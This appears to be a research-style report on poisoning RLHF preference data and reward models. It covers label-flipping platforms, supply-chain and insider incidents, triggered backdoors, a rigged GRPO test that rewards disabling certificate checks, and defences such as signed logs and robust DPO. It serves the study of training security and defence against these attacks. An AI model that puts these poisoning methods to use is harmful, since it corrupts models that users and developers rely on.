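In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) tested an attack in which the attacker controls the software that a customer uses to train a reward model and run PPO. A small classifier in the software checks every preference pair the customer uploads for the attacker's target subject. If any pairs match, the software swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some or all of them before training begins. If none match, it works normally, which helps it keep a good reputation.

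In the experiment, the customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 of Anthropic's preference pairs, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to their classifier, and reversed the preferences in different shares of the hate speech pairs. They trained two small reward models, based on DistilBERT and GPT-2, and tested their accuracy on separate Anthropic pairs.

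| Hate-speech pairs reversed | Approximate number | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 390 | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 770 | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 1,160 | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 1,550 | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy understates the damage on hate speech. If a quarter of the test pairs also contained hate speech, and the clean models were equally accurate on every subject, the last row implies that DistilBERT's accuracy on hate speech fell from 66% to about 39%. GPT-2's would have fallen to about 53%, little better than guessing. A customer who saw only an overall score of 59%, with no clean model for comparison, might think the task was hard.

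The attack needs no trigger, because the software can also reverse the honest labels that would outvote a single annotator.

There is weaker evidence that corrupting the reward model changes what a language model writes. Entezami and Naseh trained three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored their replies with a clean reward model. Models trained with the corrupted reward models generally got lower scores, even when only 25% of the hate-speech pairs had been reversed. But the pattern varied between models, and the largest model's scores moved towards zero, which the researchers attributed to poor-quality replies. They didn't report how many replies contained hate speech or ask people to read them.

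They also found that the corrupted reward models gave higher scores than the clean one to a set of texts related to hate speech, and inferred that these models would encourage it. This inference is shaky because only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so one reward model can give generally higher scores than another for no meaningful reason.

Large laboratories are unlikely to upload their preference data to an unknown company's website, but they may well use open-source libraries. The RLHF library TRL had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. A recent attack on a different library shows how an attacker who corrupted one could reach many of its users at once.

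LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, to the site where Python programmers download packages. They were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. The public source code was never changed, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys, but a corrupted release of an RLHF library could swap labels instead.

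### Mercor and the stolen passwords

Mercor was one of the companies that installed the malicious code. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, reports that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the LiteLLM attack to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own date of 24 March fits better with Mercor's letter.

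The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It published samples that appeared to come from the company's Slack and internal ticketing system. Reports that the thieves had also taken customers' datasets were unconfirmed at the time.

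So far, only the copying of data has been confirmed. Social Media Today wrote that the attack "could have compromised data integrity", but gave no evidence that anyone had changed a record. Neither the letter nor the statement Mercor (2026) published at the end of its investigation mentions altered data.

The thieves could in principle have altered the data. The malicious code looked for database passwords, among other things, and these often let their holder change records as well as read them. Six days would have been enough time to run a script. But the thieves' known aim was extortion, which requires only a copy, and secretly altering labels would have earned them nothing. They are therefore unlikely to have changed any training data, though Mercor hasn't said publicly whether it checked.

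According to Mercor, the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have annotators work on the customer's own platform. Mercor has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. An intruder with a vendor's passwords can't edit labels that the vendor never stores, so this arrangement may have protected some of the customers' labels.

Meta paused its work with Mercor soon after the breach. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, The Next Web reports. Later accounts seem to conflict. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended the relationship, while Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs" had increased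 their work with it. Both statements can be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory, or if Meta left after the June statement.

The Next Web attributes the pause to fears that the thieves had learned how Meta trains its models, including how it selects data and what it tells annotators, so the pause isn't evidence of corrupted labels either. That information would interest competitors. It could also help a later saboteur, because someone who has read a project's guidelines and review rules knows which wrong labels are most likely to pass.

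### Editable files, a dismissed intern and an altered prompt

Outsiders can sometimes gain an insider's access without stealing a password. In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 Google Docs from Scale AI, with thousands of pages about work for Meta, Google and xAI. Anyone with the link could open them and, in some cases, edit them. A stranger who found an editable set of guidelines could have had as much influence over the labels as a project lead.

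Nobody has reported a malicious edit, and it isn't clear whether annotators were still using the editable files. Google Docs keeps old versions, so Scale could have found a change by checking them. After the report, Scale turned off public sharing for the documents it managed.

The ByteDance case is better evidence that people inside AI companies sometimes sabotage training. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It denied rumours that the sabotage had affected 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unharmed. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million US dollars. The case shows that an employee can have both the access and the motive to sabotage training, but the intern reportedly interfered with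 training jobs, and nothing suggests the intern touched human feedback.

The two incidents at xAI in 2025 involved changes to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, rather than to its training. In February someone changed the instructions so that Grok would ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May another unauthorised change made Grok talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts.

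xAI said that whoever made the May change had got round its existing review process. It promised checks that would stop employees from changing the instructions without review, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and public copies of the instructions. Users noticed the odd replies within hours, and removing a sentence from the instructions fixed them. If someone had put the same opinion into the preference data, it could have taken months to appear, and xAI would probably have had to retrain the model.

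### Controls and the attacks they block

Companies already use most of the following controls to protect money or software. No published experiment seems to have tested them together on a real annotation project, so the table is based on how the attacks work.

| Control | Attack it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Different people write the prompts and label the answers | One annotator plants a trigger and chooses labels to match | Two people who share a trigger, or flips tied to a word that occurs naturally |
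| Two people approve each change to guidelines, stored data or training code | A project lead or engineer acts alone | Changes that the second person approves without reading |
| Least access, which lets people open and change only what their task requires | A reviewer picks out every pair on one subject, or a thief edits labels with a stolen password | Misuse of access that the job really does require |
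| Signed, append-only label records | An engineer edits or deletes labels after annotators submit them | False labels that an annotator signed |
| The laboratory's own staff relabel random samples | A lead slants the guidelines, or a reviewer slants what survives | Backdoors with rare triggers |
| Known test pairs traced to the training run | A script or corrupted library swaps labels on their way into training | New poisoned pairs added beside the originals |

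The software has to block each change until a second person approves it, so that a lone employee can't simply skip the review. xAI had a review process, but someone could bypass it. The rule should also cover labelling guidelines, which vendors may treat as ordinary documents that anyone on the team can edit.

Least access limits the damage from both dishonest employees and stolen passwords. For example, a system that only displays labels could use a database account that can't change them. Reviewers would receive work at random instead of searching for it. In the drug example, a reviewer who saw only a tenth of the pairs could have rejected at most a tenth of the honest labels, far too few to reverse the majority.

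Digital signatures can show whether a record was changed after an annotator submitted it. The annotator's device signs the prompt, both answers and the choice with a key that only the annotator holds. An engineer who later swaps the answers can't produce a valid signature for the new version. But the engineer could still delete records, so the log also has to be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not change or remove them.

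A common way to do this is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on everything before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. Changing or deleting record 500 changes fingerprint 500 and every later one. An engineer who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the vendor should send each day's last fingerprint to the laboratory. To hide a change, the engineer would then have to alter the laboratory's copy too.

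These records also let a laboratory recover from an attack. If each record carries an annotator's code, the laboratory can remove everything a dishonest person labelled.

Relabelling is the best check on the guidelines, because a slanted instruction affects every annotator. Suppose the laboratory's own staff normally agree with the contractors on 70% of money questions, and the new sentence about naming a provider reduces agreement to 40%. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, staff would need to relabel about 15 pairs to detect the change. Catching a single annotator who reversed 5% of their labels could take 3,300 pairs.

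When laboratory staff relabel a sample of a vendor's pairs to check for altered guidelines, the sample has to cover the affected subject. If only one pair in 200 is affected, a random sample would need about 3,000 pairs to include 15 of them. Taking extra samples from sensitive subjects and from work done just after a change in the guidelines would require less relabelling. The staff also have to follow the laboratory's own standard, because with the vendor's altered guidelines they would make the same choices as the contractors.

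Test pairs check the last part of the journey. The laboratory secretly notes the labels of some ordinary pairs as annotators submit them, then compares these with the labels that the training program actually uses. Suppose it chooses 600 pairs at random and an engineer has reversed 0.5% of all the records. The chance that none of the 600 has changed is

$$0.995^{600}=0.049$$

so the laboratory has about a 95% chance of discovering the swap. It makes no difference whether the engineer chose records at random or took a whole subject, as long as they couldn't tell which pairs the laboratory had noted.

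A corrupted library might swap the labels after this comparison. To catch that, the laboratory can have the finished reward model rank separate pairs for which the laboratory already knows the better answer, and report the results by subject. *RLHF Preference Data Poisoning*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's catalogue of AI weaknesses, recommends trusted tests for each subject area for this reason. In the experiment on hate speech, such a test might have shown a fall from 66% to 39% while the overall score fell by only seven points. It would still miss a backdoor whose trigger it did not include.

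An easier precaution is for a laboratory to keep to fixed library versions and wait before updating. LiteLLM said the attack did not affect users of its official Docker image because the image specified exact package versions. The malicious release was available for 40 minutes, so a laboratory that took both steps would have avoided it.

### What laws and standards ask for

Of the main official texts, only China's has detailed rules for annotators. The others treat poisoning mainly as a problem of system and file security.

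| Text | Status | What it asks for | Rules for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's annotation security standard (2025) | Recommended national standard | Separate roles, access limits, change logs, and review of every safety item (in the 2024 draft) | Yes, on training, selection and management |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law for high-risk systems, with these duties starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Good practice in labelling, and measures against data poisoning where appropriate | None, though it lists annotation as a step in preparing data |
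| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary | Protection against insiders, and checks for tampering with training data | None on security, though developers document how they annotate data |
| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy (2025) | Voluntary reference | Common terms for attacks and defences | None |
| AI data security guidance from the US and allies (May 2025) | Voluntary | Tracking where data came from, signing changes and controlling access | None |

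The public can read the Chinese rules only in draft. The draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), appeared for comment in April 2024, and the government issued the final version a year later. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft in October 2025, it had not found a full public copy of the final text. A commercial catalogue sells the final standard, *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025), and lists it as valid. Some requirements may have changed between the draft and the final version.

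The draft divides the work among annotators, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who make spot checks. Nobody may hold two of these roles on the same task. Annotators can open only the data for their own assignments, and a company that removes someone over a security risk must cancel their access at the same time. When someone corrects a label, the company must record both versions, who made each one and when. This record would expose an engineer's edit made through the official tool, but the draft doesn't require signatures or an append-only log to catch edits made directly in the database.

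Data meant to make a model safer gets extra protection. It should be in a separate database with its own access rules, and at least one reviewer must approve every item. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch break the rules, the company must discard the whole batch.

This threshold would work against careless contractors but do little against a saboteur. The 212 pairs that were enough for a DPO attack made up 0.5% of the dataset, a tenth of the threshold. Reviewers would have to find the pairs one by one, and the batch rule wouldn't require anyone to recheck the rest of that annotator's work. The draft also doesn't stop the same annotator from writing a prompt and ranking its answers, a gap that Rando and Tramèr pointed out in 2023.

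The Chinese draft also has a political purpose. The CSET translators note that its idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A reviewer who follows the draft would reject honest answers on certain subjects, and the change logs would help managers find annotators who kept writing them. Companies elsewhere can still benefit from separating roles and logging changes, but these measures only protect whatever standard the people in charge have chosen.

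The annotation standard is a recommendation, but developers may have practical reasons to follow it. A related Chinese standard, also translated by CSET, supports the registration and testing of generative AI services and refers to the annotation standard.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names data poisoning and calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so it doesn't automatically cover a general chatbot. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

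Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to protect them against cyberattacks, and the EU's code of practice describes how they can meet it. The code covers sabotage by insiders and, most relevant to human feedback, calls for checking training data for signs of tampering. But its background checks apply only to employees and contractors who could get access to a model's unreleased weights. An annotator at a vendor never has that access, so a laboratory could follow the background-check rule fully without learning anything about the people who label its data.

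NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attackers partly by whether they control the training examples, the labels or both. This helps distinguish annotators who only rate ready-made answers from those who also write prompts. NIST's taxonomy sets no requirements and leaves companies to decide how to vet annotators.

The guidance from the US and its allies comes closest to the record-keeping described above. The National Security Agency and the FBI wrote it with other US agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends digital signatures for changes to data and a signed, append-only record of where the data came from, so that nobody can alter either undetected. None of its ten recommended practices concerns annotators, so a vendor could follow all ten and still preserve a saboteur's labels unchanged.

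## Can training tolerate bad labels, or do without them?

Training can tolerate many random mistakes if the laboratory has enough data. Deliberately false labels are harder to deal with, and the defences with mathematical proofs apply to models much simpler than a chatbot. Automatic checks can replace the labels entirely, but then the people who write the checks have more influence than any rater had.

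### Correcting for random mistakes

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. They replace the DPO loss with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-)$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and $\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)$ is the loss for the opposite label. In the bank-caller example, these were 0.31 for the honest label and 1.31 for the reversed one. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. Nine honest labels and one reversed label then average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the honest label, so the errors cancel out over many pairs.

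Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, where the more positive review counted as better, and reversed 40% of the labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 after the reversal, while the corrected version still scored 0.99. The same correction in a reward model raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.94. In theory, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed, the correction requires $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as clean data would, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times at 40%.

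The method fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. The correction increases every label's push by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, whether the label is true or false. At a flip rate of 10%, the honest label's push in the bank-caller example rises from 0.27 to 0.39 and the reversed label's from 0.73 to 0.86. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the method pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and they rely on honest labels to outnumber the flipped ones. Honest labels don't outnumber flipped ones on prompts that contain a rare trigger.

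The earlier example of 500 raters shows the difference. Honest raters prefer answer A 80% of the time, and the laboratory sets $\varepsilon$ to 20%. If A wins a share $p'$ of the labels, the corrected loss trains the model to treat A's true share as $(p'-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

| Where the bad labels are | How often A appears to win | What the corrected loss teaches |
|---|---|---|
| One label in five reversed, spread evenly | 68% | 80% |
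| Four labels in five reversed, on prompts with a rare word | 32% | 20% |

The correction recovers the honest preference when the flipped labels are spread evenly. On prompts with the rare word, it treats the few honest labels as errors and moves the model further towards the attacker's answer.

A laboratory also has to find the right value of $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on data held back from training, but if those data came from the same raters, they would contain false labels too.

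### Dropping the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence against chosen flips. It uses their earlier finding that, in a log-linear model, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount. The laboratory can calculate the size of that change for every pair before training starts, without knowing which labels are false:

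1. Turn each prompt and answer into a list of features, $\psi(x,y)$.
2. Give each pair the score $s=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)\rVert$, which measures how much its two answers differ.
3. Drop the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the laboratory thinks possible.
4. Train with DPO on the rest.

Suppose answer A has the features (0.6, 0.8) and answer B has (0.8, −0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 1.4), which has length 1.41, so with $\beta=0.1$ the score is 0.141. Reversing the label changes the difference to (0.2, −1.4), which has the same length, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label. A softer version keeps every pair but gives less weight to the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, and the higher the score, the lower the weight.

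The method drops the pairs on which a false label would do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels are false, so it can also lose honest labels. Some of the dropped pairs may be the clearest examples in the dataset, since an answer that protects the user is likely to differ a lot from one that helps a thief.

The cost of losing honest pairs has a limit. Yang and colleagues again assume that no feature list is longer than 1, so no score exceeds $2\beta$. If $N$ is the total number of pairs, dropping $K$ of them shifts the average gradient on clean data by at most

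$$\frac{4\beta K}{N}=4\times0.1\times0.05=0.02$$

when $\beta$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 5% of the pairs. For comparison, the average gradient at the start of training can't be longer than 0.1. Flips among the remaining pairs can add about 0.01, for a total of 0.03.

With no defence, the same number of flips could shift the gradient by at most $2\beta K/N$, or 0.01. The guaranteed limit with trimming is three times as high, and a sharper version that uses the actual scores is never lower than the limit with no defence. Trimming can still help in practice, because dropping pairs changes little if they resemble the ones that remain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't rank one method above another.

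A limit on the finished model is harder to get. It requires dividing by the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. With $\beta=0.1$ and the 384 features Yang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the curvature can't exceed about 0.000026. Dividing 0.02 by that gives a limit of more than 750 on how far the weights can move, which is far enough to reverse almost any preference. The team therefore also tested regularisation, which penalises moving away from the starting model.

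Their main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and set $\beta$ to 1. They flipped 30% of the labels and trained log-linear models on features from a small text encoder. The table shows how far each model was from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 possible replies to each prompt, so lower is better. The targeted attack used flips that together pushed the model towards the opposite of what it would otherwise have learned.

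| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularisation | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The random-noise correction by Chowdhury and colleagues did best on the errors it was designed for, but under the targeted attack it produced a model nearly four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did.

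Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming would drop. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than doing nothing, because only 42% of the flipped pairs scored highly enough to be dropped. After the laboratory had discarded 48,000 pairs, about 25% of the remaining labels were still false. Regularisation produced most of the reduction in distance against this attack, and adding trimming reduced the distance by another 9%.

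The defence also does some harm when nobody attacks. If a laboratory wrongly assumes that 30% of its labels are false and trims accordingly, its model ends up 0.018 from the clean model, or 0.007 with the softer version. Even without trimming, regularisation moves the model 0.069 from the clean one, which is more damage than randomly flipping 30% of labels did to ordinary DPO.

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They compared only two replies per prompt, so these results aren't on the same scale as those above.

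| Dataset | Share flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trimming | Trimming and regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's preference data | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's preference data | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

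The combined defence helped a lot when 30% of labels were false but made things worse when 5% were. Most of the backdoor attacks described earlier needed 5% or less.

None of these attacks used a trigger, and a backdoor would barely change an average over ordinary prompts. Trimming could easily miss a backdoor, because the score depends on how much the two answers differ, and a strange word in the prompt may not affect that. A rater who knew about the defence could flip the labels only on pairs with similar answers. A rater who also writes prompts could submit correctly labelled pairs with very different answers, which would fill the quota of $K$ and leave the false labels in place.

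The proofs cover only log-linear models, and in a language model the scores would change during training. Yang and colleagues tested a very small neural network, with eight hidden units, under the 30% attack. The distance from the clean model was 0.213 with ordinary DPO, 0.141 with regularisation, and 0.115 with both regularisation and trimming. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106. Doing that for a large language model would take a lot of computation, because every pair would need a separate gradient calculation.

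### When the attacker can change anything

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the dataset and alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs in any way, including the answers. Yang and colleagues list it among defences against random noise, but its attacker is stronger than the one in their own paper.

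The method fits a reward model, keeps the share $1-\varepsilon$ of pairs that the model fits best, refits it to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Dropping the most surprising labels makes sense against scattered false labels, which contradict the honest ones. But the method would have kept the poisoned examples that Wu and colleagues made, because they were easier to learn than clean ones.

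Mandal and colleagues keep every reward model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these models. This prevents the policy from relying on a high score that only a few doubtful pairs support.

They prove limits on how much reward the finished policy can lose. If the data are informative about every feature, the limit grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted share, $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker assumptions, it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would therefore reduce the limit to about a quarter in the best case, to half with the square root, and only to 71% with the fourth root. The limits also grow with the number of features, in one case to the power of 1.5, so they may guarantee very little for a model with hundreds of features.

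A rare trigger violates the assumption behind the best of these results. The theorem requires that, for every direction in the feature space, a measure of the information in the data be at least five times the corrupted share. Honest pairs contain almost no information about a word that only the attacker uses. A better algorithm couldn't solve this from the labels alone, because the dataset would look the same if people really did want different answers whenever that word appeared. The laboratory needs outside knowledge, such as the rule that no password should unlock bomb-making instructions.

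The experiments by Mandal and colleagues used a simulated grid world, and they leave the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

### Making it pointless to exaggerate

Some raters may want to pull the model towards their own taste. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), one rater cares only about brevity and another only about completeness. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while reply B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for completeness. A system that maximises the raters' total satisfaction chooses A, because A's total is 1 and B's is 0.75.

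Now the first rater pretends to dislike completeness as strongly as they like brevity. The total for A appears to fall to 0.5, while B stays at 0.75, so the system chooses B. The liar's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the satisfaction that the best policy would give, or 1% with 100 raters. The result follows from a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

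Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each quality, then takes the median for each quality separately. Suppose three raters value length at −1, 0.2 and 0.4. The average is −0.13 and the median is 0.2. If the first rater exaggerates to −10, the average falls to −3.13 but the median stays at 0.2. That rater can move the median only by reporting a value above 0.2, which would make the answers even longer.

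The 1% result does not apply to the median because the median relies on an extra assumption, that the model can adjust each quality without affecting the others. This is often false for real answers, since it is hard to make a reply both shorter and more complete. Raters can also still gain a little by lying, because the laboratory has to estimate each rater's values from a limited number of labels, $n$. The possible gain is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so four times as many labels halve it.

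If $d$ is the number of qualities, the loss in accuracy is limited, apart from constants and a measure of how well the data cover the best policy, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first part arises because the median can differ from the average, and halving it takes four times as many raters. The second part would then quadruple unless each rater labelled 16 times as many pairs, which would raise the total number of labels 64-fold. The factor $k$ in the second part remains even if all the raters want the same thing.

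The guarantee covers one person lying alone, not a coordinated group. A median still limits what a small group can do. If colluders make up 10% of raters and all report the same extreme value, they move the result only to the 56th percentile of the honest raters' values. At 30% they move it to the 71st percentile, and a majority can set it to any value.

This would be difficult to apply to a large annotation project. The laboratory would have to know who gave each label, and 100 labels per person are far too few to estimate hundreds of values. The proof also assumes that a liar invents one false set of tastes and labels every pair by it. Someone who answers honestly except on prompts about a certain company doesn't fit that assumption, unless one of the measured qualities happens to capture the company.

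### Replacing the raters

A laboratory can avoid preference labels by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, a rule scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. With rule-based rewards, there are no outside preference labels to corrupt. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because, used this way, it is "essentially robust to preference data poisoning". They cite one exception, a decentralised system in which untrusted computers generate the answers.

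People still write the problems and the rules. In an invented example, an expert writes a programming task that requires connecting to a server, and the test that checks solutions. The test server has an invalid security certificate. A secure program rejects the certificate and fails the test, while a program containing `verify=False` passes. The model then learns to turn off the security check, and the faulty test looks like an ordinary oversight.

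This attack has the same limit as PPO poisoning, because training can reward only behaviour the model already sometimes produces. If one solution in ten turns off the check, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one that does. If only one in a million does, the chance is 0.0016%.

A slanted rubric can be more effective than its weight suggests. The usual form of GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into

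$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one of which rewards naming a certain company. All 16 answers meet the other nine, and eight also name the company. The rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so $A_i$ is +1 for the answers that name the company and −1 for the rest. Training would use the same values if half the answers were completely right and half completely wrong. As the model gets better at meeting the honest criteria, the dishonest one can become the only criterion it still learns from.

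With fewer people, each one also has more influence. On a project with 10,000 raters doing equal work, each supplies 0.01% of the labels. If 200 experts write equal shares of the rubrics, each supplies 0.5%. The smallest DPO attack poisoned the same share of the data, although nobody knows whether rubrics have a similar threshold. Experts who write both the prompt and its rubric, as on the Mercor project described earlier, could put a secret trigger in the prompt and use the rubric to reward whatever response they want when it appears.

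Another substitute for human labels is an AI judge, a language model that compares two answers according to written principles and picks the better one. This removes rented accounts, tired raters and lone saboteurs, but it also removes the disagreement between annotators that limits the damage they do. A mistaken principle affects every label, much as an altered sentence in the annotators' guidelines would.

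A model that labels data in place of human annotators may itself have been trained on human preferences. If a laboratory used a reward model like the ones Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the new labels would contain the same false preferences. Labelling more pairs wouldn't correct them, and a second copy of the model would repeat them. Models from different developers would be a better check, provided that the developers hadn't all trained on the same public dataset.

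If a laboratory uses AI to draft its rubrics or principles from user feedback, poisoned feedback could put an attacker's rule into them, as happened with the AI agent's instructions described earlier. Keeping clean test data would help here too.

Rules can't check everything users want. A computer has no simple test for whether a reply to a grieving person is kind or a summary of a political argument is fair. Project Lily shows that OpenAI still values human judgement on such questions, but it doesn't show how much of OpenAI's training depends on that judgement.

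Where a test or rubric is enough, a second person can check it. A reviewer could expose a faulty connection test by running it on a program known to be secure and seeing the program fail. To check a rubric, the laboratory could ask a second expert to write one for the same prompt without seeing the first, then score the same answers with both. If answers that name a particular company consistently score higher under the first rubric than under the second, the laboratory should ask the first rubric's author why.
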